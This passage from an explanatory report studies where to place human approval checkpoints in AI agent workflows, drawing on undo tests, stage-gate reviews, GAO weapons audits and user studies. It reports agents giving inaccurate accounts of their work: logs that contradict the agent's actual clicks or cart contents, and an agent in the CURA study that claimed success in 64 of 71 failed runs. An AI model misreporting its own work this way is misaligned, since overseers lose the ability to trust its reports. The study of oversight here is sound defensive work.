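| None | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | Stopped, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | Stopped, later work kept | Stopped, later work kept |

Restoring the whole copy erased the later work every time. The safer methods avoided this by stopping whenever they couldn't separate the two edits. When they stop, someone has to decide what to keep, so an undo command may need its own human checkpoint.

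The same problem appeared in Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their work. Each recorded version is a commit, and the usual undo command goes back by one. This worked in the ordinary case, but when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the current line of work and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file survived on disk. During a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way.

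In SQLite, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent started, so a simple comparison would have shown a perfect recovery even though the new row was lost. A more careful procedure saved the value the agent replaced and restored it only if the agent's value was still there. It restored the old value when the later edit was in a different row, and changed nothing when someone had edited the same row.

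Closing a browser tab was even less predictable. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in plain text boxes, but Safari lost it. All three lost text in editors that allow formatting. The same action in the same kind of program can therefore be reversible or irreversible, depending on details an agent is unlikely to check.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undoing fails in practice. They also made the changes one after another, whereas real colleagues may edit a file while the undo is running. Microsoft similarly warns that in cloud services, restoring the original state can overwrite the work of other programs running at the same time.

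### What "reversible" has to specify

A label such as "reversible" doesn't give enough information to decide where to place a checkpoint. The tests above failed because the description of the undo left out one of three facts: who can carry it out, how long it remains possible, and who has already seen or used the result. For the original billing plan, with a 30-day delay added to the deletion, an owner might record these facts as follows.

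| Step | Who can undo it | Until when | Who has seen or used the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Load the records | The agent | Until the switch | Nobody |
| 7. Switch billing over | The agent | About an hour, until new orders arrive | Staff |
| 8. Issue invoices | The agent, with credit notes | Until the accounts for the period close | Customers |
| 9. Charge cards | Whoever may issue refunds | Until the payment company's deadline | Customers and their banks |
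| 10. Email customers | Nobody | – | Customers |
| 11. Delete the old database | The owner | 30 days | Staff who look for it |

The first column of answers matters because an agent in the middle of a job can't use an undo that only someone else can perform. If only the owner may issue refunds, the agent can't compensate for step 9 on its own, and a saga that relies on it to do so will stop halfway. For the deletion, the restriction helps the firm, because an agent that could empty the 30-day store could also destroy the backup by mistake.

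The deadline for undoing a step has to be longer than the time people take to notice a mistake and respond. If the owner usually takes two hours to answer, a checkpoint just after step 7 comes too late for a clean switch back. The agent should instead ask before the switch or wait until the owner is at a desk. The same step can go ahead without approval when someone is watching the new system.

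## Stage-gate reviews in product development and weapons programmes

Companies that develop products and governments that buy weapons run long projects in which each phase uses the results of the previous one. They can't recover most of the money they spend, so many hold a formal review before each large commitment. These reviews are a slow kind of human checkpoint, usually with a committee instead of a single owner.

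### What happens at a gate

*Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) describes the best-known version, the stage-gate process. A company divides the development of a product into stages, such as a first study, a business case, development, testing and launch. Before each stage, senior managers meet at a gate to decide whether to fund that stage. The team brings agreed deliverables, such as a market study or test results, and the managers judge them against criteria such as expected profit and technical risk. They let the project continue, stop it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. Cooper traces the first generation of such processes to NASA in the 1960s.

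An agent's owner could use the same four choices. In the reordered billing plan, the owner reviews drafts of the invoices, charges and emails before the agent releases anything. If some invoices look wrong, the most useful choice is to send the agent back to the field mapping, but a prompt with only "approve" and "refuse" doesn't offer it.

### Why gates come before spending rises

Early stages of a project usually cost much less than later ones. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) write that gates are meant to increase commitment stage by stage, which limits what a company can lose on a bad idea.

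The following example uses invented numbers. A product needs three stages that cost 1, 4 and 20 million euros, and it earns 50 million if all three succeed. Half of such products fail in the first stage, 40% of the rest in the second, and 10% of those still left in the third. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the expected earnings are 13.5 million.

| How the company commits | Expected spending (million euros) | Expected profit (million euros) |
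|---|---|---|
| To all three stages at the start | 25 | −11.5 |
| With one gate, before stage 2 | 13 | 0.5 |
| With one gate, before stage 3 | 11 | 2.5 |
| With both gates | 9 | 4.5 |
| With both gates, but managers stop only half of the failed projects each time | 14.5 | −1.0 |

With gates, the company buys an option in stages. Spending the first million gives it the right, but not the duty, to spend the next four million once it knows more. If it can hold only one review, the better place is before stage 3, when managers can use the results of both earlier stages and the largest sum is still unspent. In the calculation for the original billing plan, a single check was also worth most just before the deletion.

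In the last row, the gates are in the right places and the information is correct, but the project loses money because the managers too often let failed work continue.

### Knowledge points in weapons programmes

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the most expensive weapons programmes every year. In most of these reviews, it has compared the programmes with three "knowledge points", at which a programme should have certain evidence before it commits more money. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2018 summarises what a programme should know at each point, and the 2022 edition lists practices that provide the evidence.

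| Review | What the programme should know | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start of system development | Technology, time and funding match what the customer needs | Critical technologies work in a realistic environment; engineers have completed a preliminary design review |
| Critical design review | The design is stable and performs as expected | Engineers have released 90% of the drawings and tested a prototype of the whole system |
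| Start of production | The factory can meet its cost, schedule and quality targets | Critical processes work on a pilot production line |

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* of June 2022 explains that gaps in early knowledge can cascade through design and production. In this respect, a weak design is much like the billing agent's faulty field mapping. Even so, more than half of the 40 major programmes that GAO reviewed that year had begun system development without showing that their critical technologies worked in a realistic environment.

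GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) compares programmes that followed three of these practices with those that did not. Schedule growth here means how much longer a programme took than first planned.

| Practice | Schedule growth with it | Schedule growth without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a preliminary design review before system development | 11.6% | 46.3% |
| Release at least 90% of drawings by the critical design review | 10.3% | 50.3% |
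| Test a prototype of the whole system by the critical design review | 13.3% | 43.2% |

Unit costs fell by 13.1% in programmes that completed the preliminary design review on time and rose by 33.6% in the others. In 2022, GAO repeated the analysis with 27 programmes and again found significant differences for all three practices. Schedule growth was 31 to 46 percentage points lower in programmes that followed them, and unit cost growth was 26 to 49 points lower.

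These differences are large, but they are correlations among a small number of programmes. A team with a simple design can finish its drawings early and stay on schedule whether or not anybody holds a review. GAO reported such correlations five years in a row, but these aren't five independent confirmations, because the 2022 sample was only three programmes larger than the previous year's. Contrary to the other results, programmes that tested their critical processes on a pilot line before production had more schedule growth than those that didn't, and GAO could not explain why.

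Levine's *Annual Weapons Acquisition Assessment* (2019) criticised GAO's 2019 report for blaming recent cost growth partly on missing knowledge without showing that the programmes with less knowledge caused it. The growth came from larger orders, and once these were accounted for, the Department of Defense had gained $3.9 billion in buying power. Levine still considered the knowledge benchmarks a useful early warning, especially when the department was trying to buy weapons faster.

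### Starting production before testing ends

None of the three significant results directly compares programmes that finished testing before production with programmes that overlapped the two. The closest is the prototype result, in which testing the whole system by the critical design review was associated with about 30 points less schedule growth in both years. The latest assessment, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), describes individual cases of overlap.

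The Air Force plans to decide on production of a new radar for the B-52 bomber after very little flight testing. Programme officials consider this a reasonable risk because some fighters already use the radar, but GAO says that starting production with limited tests of a complete system often leads to slow and expensive rework. The programme is already about 31 months late in starting production, and its unit cost has risen by more than 15%. These problems arose before production began, so overlapping testing with production can't have caused them.

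The F-22 fighter's new sensor programme is a clearer example of getting around a gate. The Air Force did not have enough flight-test data to meet the requirements for a production decision, so it moved the work to a separate route for rapid fielding. This let it buy hardware for 30 sets in advance while testing continued. Then a subcomponent failed, and the first flight test with the new hardware slipped from March to May 2026. To keep its September completion date, the programme planned to shorten the flight tests. Officials acknowledged that the tests could still force changes to the hardware, but said the need was urgent.

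An agent's checkpoint can fail in both of these ways. If the billing agent needs approval to charge a card but not to place a hold on one, it can tie up 200 customers' money before the owner has seen anything. The checkpoint therefore has to cover every action that makes the commitment, whatever the tool is called. And if the emails must go out by five o'clock, any delay in earlier steps reduces the time left for review, unless the deadline moves too.

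Years of design instability delayed construction of the Navy's Constellation-class frigate, and in November 2025 the Navy cut the programme from 20 ships to two. GAO had earlier recommended that the Navy assess whether the design should be complete before work began on the second ship.

GAO also found weak entry requirements for the department's rapid pathway, which is meant to take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies. Another 11 had not identified their critical technologies when they started. The Army identified the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle only seven years after the programme was assigned to the pathway, and several turned out to be immature. Reviewers can't ask for evidence about a risk nobody has written down, so the billing agent's report should also list the assumptions behind its mapping,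 such as "all prices are monthly".

By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. But it is a new version of an established aircraft, so the job was probably easier from the start.

### When stopping is no longer a real choice

A gate limits losses only if the people in charge are willing and able to stop the project. *Gates Types and Their Components*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, calls gate decisions the weakest part of product development. *Scrapping new product development efforts*, a literature review, describes managers who ignore warning signs and keep putting resources into failing projects.

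In an experiment published in 1998, Jeffrey Schmidt and Roger Calantone found that managers tended to commit strongly to innovative projects and often kept investing in them as they failed. This complicates the option argument, because innovative projects are uncertain and their managers should gain the most from being able to stop.

Money already spent should not affect the decision to continue a project. A project that needs another 20 million euros to earn an expected 15 million should stop, whether it has cost 5 million or 500 million so far. But if a project near its end needs only 2 million more, an expected 15 million is a good reason to finish it, even if the whole project will make a loss. A high rate of approval at late gates is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that managers are counting past spending as a reason to continue.

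Institutions can make stopping harder still. According to Legis1's summary of a June 2026 GAO report, the Department of Defense has to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need. Programmes then have an incentive to spend the money quickly, before someone moves it elsewhere. In 2025, the department announced it would cancel the E-7A radar aircraft, and the Air Force paused the contracts. GAO reports that Congress then gave the programme more money and barred the department from using appropriated funds to end it. Congress may have had good reasons, but a review inside the department could no longer end the programme.

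Stopping a programme also costs money. The Army expects to pay about $65 million to end its contracts for the M-10 Booker, a combat vehicle it cancelled after more than seven years of development. An agent's owner should know before the agent starts what losses stopping it would cause, since they grow at each commitment boundary.

Reviewers may find it easier to stop part of a project than all of it. GAO notes in its 2023 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* that leading companies remove features that threaten the schedule and are willing to end a product that no longer has a sound business case. Similarly, the billing owner could release the clearly correct invoices and hold the doubtful ones. The timing of such cuts also matters. The B-52 programme dropped five of 25 planned radar capabilities only after it had signed a development contract, and GAO concluded that the approach had led to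 higher costs and a less capable radar.

### Strict criteria and new information

Deciding in advance when to stop a project can guard against attachment to it, but enforcing those criteria strictly can also make the project less flexible. Sethi and Iqbal (2008) surveyed 120 projects that used the stage-gate process in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*. They found that projects were less flexible where managers repeatedly and strictly enforced objective criteria. Inflexible projects more often failed to learn, particularly when the company's technology was changing fast. Novel products from projects that had failed to learn did worse in the market.

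The survey can't establish that strict gates caused these failures, because managers may have tightened reviews of projects that were already in trouble. Its result about poor sales concerns novel products, so it isn't evidence against strict criteria for routine ones.

A small change to the billing example shows how a strict criterion can go wrong. If the owner requires the sum of all prices to be the same in the old and new systems, the faulty mapping still passes. But if the agent notices the missing billing period and correctly converts a yearly price of 600 euros to a monthly price of 50, the sums no longer match and the check rejects the correct mapping. It would be better to set the required outcome in advance ("no customer pays twice for the same period") and let the agent and owner change how they test for it.

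Product developers have tried to soften their gates. The PDMA Handbook of New Product Development distinguishes a rigid gate, where missing one criterion can end a project, from a flexible gate, which lets a few tasks with long lead times start early. Cooper proposed "fuzzy" gates, which depend on the situation and can approve a project subject to conditions. But in their survey, Sethi and Iqbal found that conditional approval did not reduce the harm associated with strict criteria.

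Cooper and Zhao nevertheless recommend conditional approval as the default. They argue that teams now treat passing the gate as the goal, and spend their time on slides and rehearsals instead of learning from customers. They therefore want managers to let a project continue unless there is a good reason to stop it, and to use the meeting to plan the next tests. In support, they cite a survey in which only 30% of the projects approved for development succeeded in the market, which they call worse than a coin toss. This comparison is misleading, because if only 10% of all proposals would have succeeded, choosing a group in which 30% do triples the success rate.

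Their advice also assumes that a company can correct its course after the decision, so it is reasonable for the billing agent's reversible steps but not for the deletion of the old database. Cooper and Zhao recognise a related danger in software teams that work in short cycles, where a project can continue from one cycle to the next without anybody reconsidering it. They propose watching a few measures continuously and calling a review when one worsens, rather than on a fixed date, but they found no existing dashboard that does this for product development. The billing agent could similarly stop for review after a run of declined cards.

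How strict a gate should be may also depend on who is doing the work. *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (Robey, Hellman and colleagues, 2019) concluded that experienced teams gain more from flexibility and inexperienced teams gain more from structure, though both need some of each. An owner might likewise give an agent fixed criteria for its first migration and relax the criteria after several successful migrations.

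### How agents differ from development projects

Managers at a stage gate mostly decide whether a project is still worth its remaining cost, whereas the owner at an agent's checkpoint usually still wants the job done and has to find out whether the agent has made a mistake. A committee can be good at judging a project's worth and poor at finding mistakes, so evidence about gates can't be used to estimate how often a checkpoint would catch an agent's mistakes.

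The gates in a weapons programme are months or years apart, so reviewers have time to order another test or ask an outside expert. An agent can reach its next checkpoint within minutes, and its owner may face many more of them, so approval fatigue is a greater concern when reviewing agents than it is for committees. Attachment to past work might be a smaller concern, because an agent can redo a morning's work without anyone losing years of a career. The owner may still be reluctant to order the rework if the new system was due to be running that afternoon.

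The field evidence is also hard to use for estimating how much gates would help an agent. *Accelerating product developments via phase-gate processes* reports on 43 developments in 18 companies and concludes that well-managed gates can considerably improve resource use and time to market. But the study looked for best practice among companies that already used gates, so it can't show how the same projects would have done without them. Agents allow a better comparison because a researcher can run the same task many times and change only where the agent stops.

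A gate committee brings together people from marketing, engineering, production and finance, who notice different problems. An owner can easily copy this advantage. In the billing firm, the bookkeeper who recorded the customer's payment in March might spot the wrong invoice at once.

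## Experiments on when people check an agent's work

Zhou and colleagues gave people the same agent, task and mistake, and changed only when the agent stopped for them to check its work. They were testing their scheduling model, which places checks to minimise the user's time.

### How eight people looked for mistakes

The researchers began by watching eight people supervise three existing agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. Each person did five tasks, for 40 trials in total. The tasks were booking travel, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. People checked every step of their first task, but only the final result of the other four.

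Seven of the eight participants disliked reviewing the agent's work only at the end. One said the result was so far from the request that the run had been a waste of time. Checking everything was no more popular, and another participant would rather have done the job alone than check everything. Some agents let the user take over at any moment, but six participants said this still left them unsure when to check.

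In five trials, people failed to identify an error. Two were hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent had chosen badly. The other three were in Overcooked, where people saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the step that had caused it. The agent had carried on after its mistake, and people expected it to correct itself later.

The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's log and what the agent had done. In one booking, the log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A reviewer who reads only the log would approve that step wherever the checkpoint was placed.

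### Two schedules compared

The main study had 48 participants from a university community. The agent was simulated, so the researchers could fix its speed and choose where it went wrong. Each person did three kinds of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with review at the end. The two versions of each task had an error at the same position but different content, such as office supplies in one shopping trial and fitness equipment in the other. The order of tasks and schedules varied between people. A seventh trial contained no error, so that participants couldn't assume there would always be one.

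Participants repaired errors as the model assumes, by clicking back through the steps to find the first faulty one.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Average time with model-placed checks | Time saved compared with end review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 225 seconds | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 216 seconds | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 265 seconds | 15.6% |

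Across all three tasks, the average time fell 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred end review.

Each confirmation took 38% less time than a single check at the end, because people only had to think about the most recent steps. Two such confirmations still take about 24% longer than one check at the end. The overall saving came from spending 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work. Participants spent nearly four fifths of the total time waiting for the agent.

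### Most of the saving came from early errors

Intermediate checks cut the time needed for the task by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they made the task take 4.5% longer, because a check made before the error finds nothing.

The 13.54% is an average over trials that all contained an error. At the success rates in the table, about a third of real runs would contain none, and the extra checks on those runs would be wasted. If an error-free run loses the same 4.5% as a run with a late error, and no run has more than one error, a rough estimate is that the intermediate checks would save about 7% on average in a twelve-step job with a 91% success rate per step.

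The assumed success rates came from trial runs with agents available in 2025, and newer agents do better. In *CURA* (2026), a study of failure alarms, an agent failed 71 of 361 tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. If each task took twelve steps, the agent's success rate would be about 98% per step. At that rate, and under the same rough assumptions, the schedule from the experiment would make the average job about 2% longer. Zhou and colleagues' model would schedule fewer checks for such an agent, but they didn't test this with people.

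The researchers also didn't test any other intermediate schedule on people, such as a single check halfway through. The experiment therefore shows that some checking along the way can save time when there is an error to find, but not that the calculated positions are better than evenly spaced ones.

The tasks also had no irreversible steps. The agent could redo any step in 10 or 20 seconds, so a missed error could at worst make the session longer. In a survey afterwards, 83% of participants agreed that intermediate checks helped to prevent harmful errors, but nothing in the experiment could do harm, so this is an opinion about other situations.

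### Reviewing the plan or reviewing the steps

Zhou and colleagues varied how often people checked completed work, whereas *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared involving people before the work with involving them during it. It analysed results from 248 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, and used simulated tools, so no real money moved.

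The agent first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent started. Independently, about half reviewed each action during execution and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. Everyone did the same six tasks, three with correct initial plans and three with flawed ones. The table shows how often each task ended with the right result.

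| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
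| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but they hide opposite effects in individual tasks.

In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one main step. The agent could carry out only one action per main step, so it skipped the second exchange. People who edited the plan could prevent this by splitting the step, but few did. Nobody who reviewed only the steps got the right result, because the missing exchange never came up for approval and they couldn't add a step during execution. In general, step-by-step approval doesn't show reviewers what the plan omits. If the billing agent's plan leaves out customers' unpaid balances, for example, reviewers will never be asked about them.

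The trip to Japan had the opposite problem, because its plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. The agent made this choice after people had reviewed the plan, so editing the plan couldn't help. Reviewing the steps significantly raised the success rate, from 3–6% to 22–23%, but more than three quarters of those reviewers still ended up with the wrong trip.

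In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and success fell significantly when people could edit it. Editing also lowered the researchers' quality ratings of the other two correct plans.

The formula used earlier for the value of a check assumes that a reviewer never spoils correct work. At the check before step 8 of the original billing plan, the chance of an error is 6.8% and the owner catches half. If the owner also introduces an equally damaging error in 2% of the cases where the work is right, the expected saving falls from 122 minutes to about 55. A checkpoint that lets the owner rewrite work needs a further test of the new version, especially when the agent was probably right.

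### When a plausible plan was wrong

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan with the highest quality rating or distrusted any other plan. They had expected editing plans to make people more critical, but calibration was about 50% in all four groups.

That average combines very different results for tasks with correct and flawed initial plans. When the plan was correct, 75% to 97% of answers were calibrated, depending on the task and group, but when it was flawed, only 3% to 27% were. Most participants trusted whatever plan they saw. The plans were neatly structured and covered most of the request, and one participant mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

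The measure is rather strict, however. It counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although the agent reached the right result in 78% of runs without help. The currency plan is a clearer case. It failed every time in the two groups that couldn't edit it, but 80% to 89% of the people in those groups trusted it.

People who edited plans were less confident in them, and planning increased mental demand and frustration. Reviewing the steps lowered confidence in the execution. But taking part did not make people better at distinguishing good work from bad, so their doubts would be a poor guide to which plans need another look.

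In a smaller experiment with a similar result, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were correct. When people could pick a line from which the model should rewrite the plan, they judged an average of 1.38 of two plans correctly, compared with 1.52 without this option. Their trust after the rewrite was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85. Neither difference was significant, so the results only hint that helping with a plan makes people trust it more without judging it better.

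He and colleagues found that 235 of 717 runs with a top-rated plan still ended with the wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but gave it a wrong detail. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some point. Current agents probably produce far fewer invalid actions, but the billing agent's field-mapping error is a case of the right action with a wrong detail.

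### Planning together with the agent

Newer systems combine several kinds of user involvement. In *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024), a system built for scientists, a researcher and an agent take turns planning and carrying out steps in a shared document. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user edits the agent's plan and must accept it before anything runs. Its designers expected this to clear up ambiguous requests and let users watch the agent less closely afterwards.

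Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested Magentic-UI with twelve employees of a large technology company. Participants could edit the plan and take over the browser, had to approve irreversible actions, and saw a summary at the end. They still got the wrong result in 16 of 31 attempts, excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

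| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items, but the cart contained two.

Checkpoints at every obvious moment were therefore not enough. The study had no group that skipped the planning stage, so it can't show whether planning together helped. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) also leaves this question open because it compares two planning interfaces with each other.

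The best comparison is *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 people used four oversight strategies on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve people's success at stopping the ones that did occur to the same degree. In terms of the formula for a check's value, early involvement seems to lower the probability of an error more than it raises the detection rate.

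This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' analysis of 95 failed runs. They judged that a task contract, a written agreement on the goal and its limits before the agent starts, would have addressed the fault in 64 of the runs, and human review in 31. This suggests that the owner should discuss requirements ("some customers pay yearly") as well as the list of steps in their first conversation with the agent.

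A well-timed checkpoint is also of little use if the person doesn't know what to test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined people supervising a coding agent whose work contained defects that produced no error message. In 23 of 71 cases, people only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its code. Some people saw evidence of the defect but didn't deal with it. Participants recognised and fixed significantly more defects in the second round of tasks, so a detection rate measured on a person's first attempt may underestimate how many defects an experienced reviewer would catch.

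### Choosing a moment that suits the person

A checkpoint interrupts the person as well as the agent. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 77% of participants disagreed that intermediate checks disrupted their flow. But these participants had no other work to do and were looking at a screen showing that the agent was working, so a check may even have been welcome.

Eight of the twelve people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to do other things while Magentic-UI ran and review its work later. Several found it tedious to catch up through long, repetitive logs, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the moment. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), people whose own work needed full concentration left the agent to work alone. Those who wanted to intervene but were unsure how stopped the agent altogether.

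Researchers studied the timing of interruptions long before these agents existed. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), which deals with short waits for agents, cites a 2004 experiment by Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey on interrupting people at different moments within a task. In such research the task is the person's own, but a natural pause in an agent's task may not be one for the user. For example, the billing agent may finish step 2 while its owner is halfway through a phone call. None of the experiments above varied the timing of checks in relation to the user's other work.

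As long as its next steps are reversible, the agent can keep working and ask for the owner's attention at the owner's next break.

A monitor can also choose when to trigger a check. The one in *CURA* observes an agent's behaviour from outside and raises an alarm when a run looks likely to fail. The alarms brought in a stronger model on 38 runs, and it rescued 23 of 70 failures. Even before the agent's first action, the monitor used evidence from the planning stage to give a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agent's own reports were a much poorer signal. It claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures and admitted failure in none. Because a model made the rescues, they don't show how well a person would respond to the same alarms.

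### Saving time and preventing harm

People can find errors faster without finding more of them. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their final accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Measuring only time would have made the new display look like a clear success. Zhou and colleagues' main study reports times and preferences but not the share of errors people missed, so it can't rule out a similar effect.

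An error's position also affects lost time and harm differently. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, late errors were the least serious because the agent had few steps to redo, but in the billing plan the late steps do the most harm. If the agent picks the wrong list of recipients just before step 10, a check before the emails go out would save almost no working time but could prevent the entire disclosure.

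*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that tests of oversight measure time, detection, the quality of the intervention, mental workload and whether the system recovers. A test of checkpoint placement would plant errors before an irreversible step, vary the checkpoint's position and count the losses that remain at the end. Until someone runs such a test with people, the 13.54% figure is evidence about rework, and an owner can't use it to decide whether to stop the agent before it deletes a database.

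## Does approving the whole plan at the start hide later risks?

Approving the whole plan at the start hides some later risks, because a plan describes only what the agent intends to do. A reviewer can object to a bad intention but can't find a mistake the agent hasn't made yet, such as the missing billing period in the field mapping. How many risks are hidden depends on the limits the owner attaches to the approval and on whether the agent has to ask again when something changes.

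### Two kinds of batching

An owner who doesn't want to answer dozens of prompts can combine them into an up-front approval, before the agent starts the work, or a release review, after the agent has finished the work but before it releases it. In the reordered billing plan, the release review covers the draft invoices, charges and emails.

| | Up-front approval | Release review |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent asks | Before step 1 | At the commitment boundary, before the first invoice goes out |
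| What the owner reads | A list of intended steps | The mapping, the totals and the drafts |
| What a correction takes | Editing the list | Repeating part of the preparation |
| What the owner can't see yet | Any mistake in carrying out the plan | Mistakes during the release, and changes after the review |

An owner can review the content of an action only if it exists at the time of approval. An owner who lets the agent email all customers before it has written the emails is still approving only the intention to send them, even if nine earlier steps are complete.

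### The case for approving the plan first

Changes to a plan take very little work. Moving the deletion of the old database to a later date means editing one line.

The owner also sees all the steps together. Deleting an unused database is sensible on its own, but only the full list shows that the agent plans to do it minutes after the first customer emails. A missing step is also visible only in the full list, which is why people who approved actions one at a time in He and colleagues' experiment never noticed that the currency exchange was missing.

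Another argument for asking early is that the owner may pay more attention before they have answered any other prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) points out that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. In usage records, people rejected 39% of plans, so plan reviews are not always a formality.

Planning can also bring out information that only the owner has. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants added personal preferences while planning. Half welcomed clarifying questions or wanted more of them, and two wanted the agent to ask all its questions in one interruption.

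An owner can also use the plan to set up later checkpoints. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to review a plan like a contract. In one of its sample comments, the user tells the agent to add a human approval step before it publishes or sends anything.

### How much a plan check saves

Suppose that 30% of the errors in the original billing plan are visible in the list of steps, and that the owner catches half of the visible ones. With the same invented losses as before, the firm would lose an expected 328 minutes if nobody checked anything. This consists of 0.068 × 600 minutes for errors that reach the customers and 0.096 × 3,000 for errors still present when the agent deletes the old database. Up-front approval then saves

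0.3 × 0.5 × 328 ≈ 49 minutes

A check just before step 8 saves 122 minutes. Up-front approval would save more only if about three quarters of the errors were visible in the plan (0.75 × 0.5 × 328 ≈ 122). In the reordered plan, a single release review saves about 156 minutes.

The plan check is still worth its ten minutes. It removes 15% of the errors, which reduces the time saved by a later check before step 8 from 122 minutes to 104. Together, the two checks save 153 minutes, about 31 more than the later check alone.

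The 30% is a guess. He et al. found that about a third of runs with a top-rated plan still ended with the wrong result, so many errors can occur later even when the plan is sound. But the calculation leaves out rework, which is smallest when the owner corrects the plan before the agent starts. It also counts only errors, although the owner can improve a plan that contains none. For example, keeping the old database for 30 days was worth about 258 minutes in the earlier calculation, and the owner can ask for that after reading one line. Plan review may be most useful for changing which steps are irreversible.

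### Choices the agent makes along the way

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that many of an agent's assumptions arise at decision points that nobody can predict during planning. In the aquarium task, a plan to look up the prices and compare them would have been correct every time, but in six of twelve attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants affected noticed. The agent also assumed that the user's family lived outside Washington State. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they were watching at the right moment.

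Asking about every such choice would again produce too many prompts. Instead, the agent can record its assumptions and list them at the next checkpoint. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, twelve people judged finished runs using three kinds of summary. They recognised 65% of the wrong results with a list of requirements and assumptions, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's process. The tasks differed between the summaries, so this is only a rough comparison. But people who accepted a wrong result often said the process had looked reasonable. A plan describes only the process, so people approving one could make the same mistake.

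The owner can also approve the plan in stages. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent may need less access to choose a plan than to carry it out. It suggests that users first authorise limited exploration and then decide separately on any request for more. The billing agent could start with permission only to read the old database. It would list the fields it had found, including the billing period, and mark those it did not intend to use. The owner would see this list before approving the rest of the plan.

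### Limits on values nobody knows yet

At the start, the plan lists "charge cards" without amounts. The owner can't approve amounts the agent hasn't calculated yet, but can set a limit on them.

Suppose 150 of the firm's 200 customers pay 50 euros a month and the other 50 pay 600 euros a year. About four of the yearly plans renew each month, so the charges for June should come to about 9,900 euros, but with the faulty mapping they come to 37,500. A limit of 12,000 euros for the month would stop the agent, although the comparison of totals at step 6 did not.

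The software has to check the whole batch against the limit before the first charge. If it only keeps a running total, it stops the agent after 12,000 euros of charges, many of them wrong. The limit also has to apply to all agents together. Otherwise, if the billing agent split the charges between two helpers with a limit of 12,000 euros each, they could charge 24,000. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a task that allows one purchase, where two agents with separate allowances buy one item each. A shared reservation prevents this.

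A limit can't catch an error that stays within it. If the agent got the period wrong for only three customers, the total would rise to 11,700 euros and the charges would go through.

### When the world changes after approval

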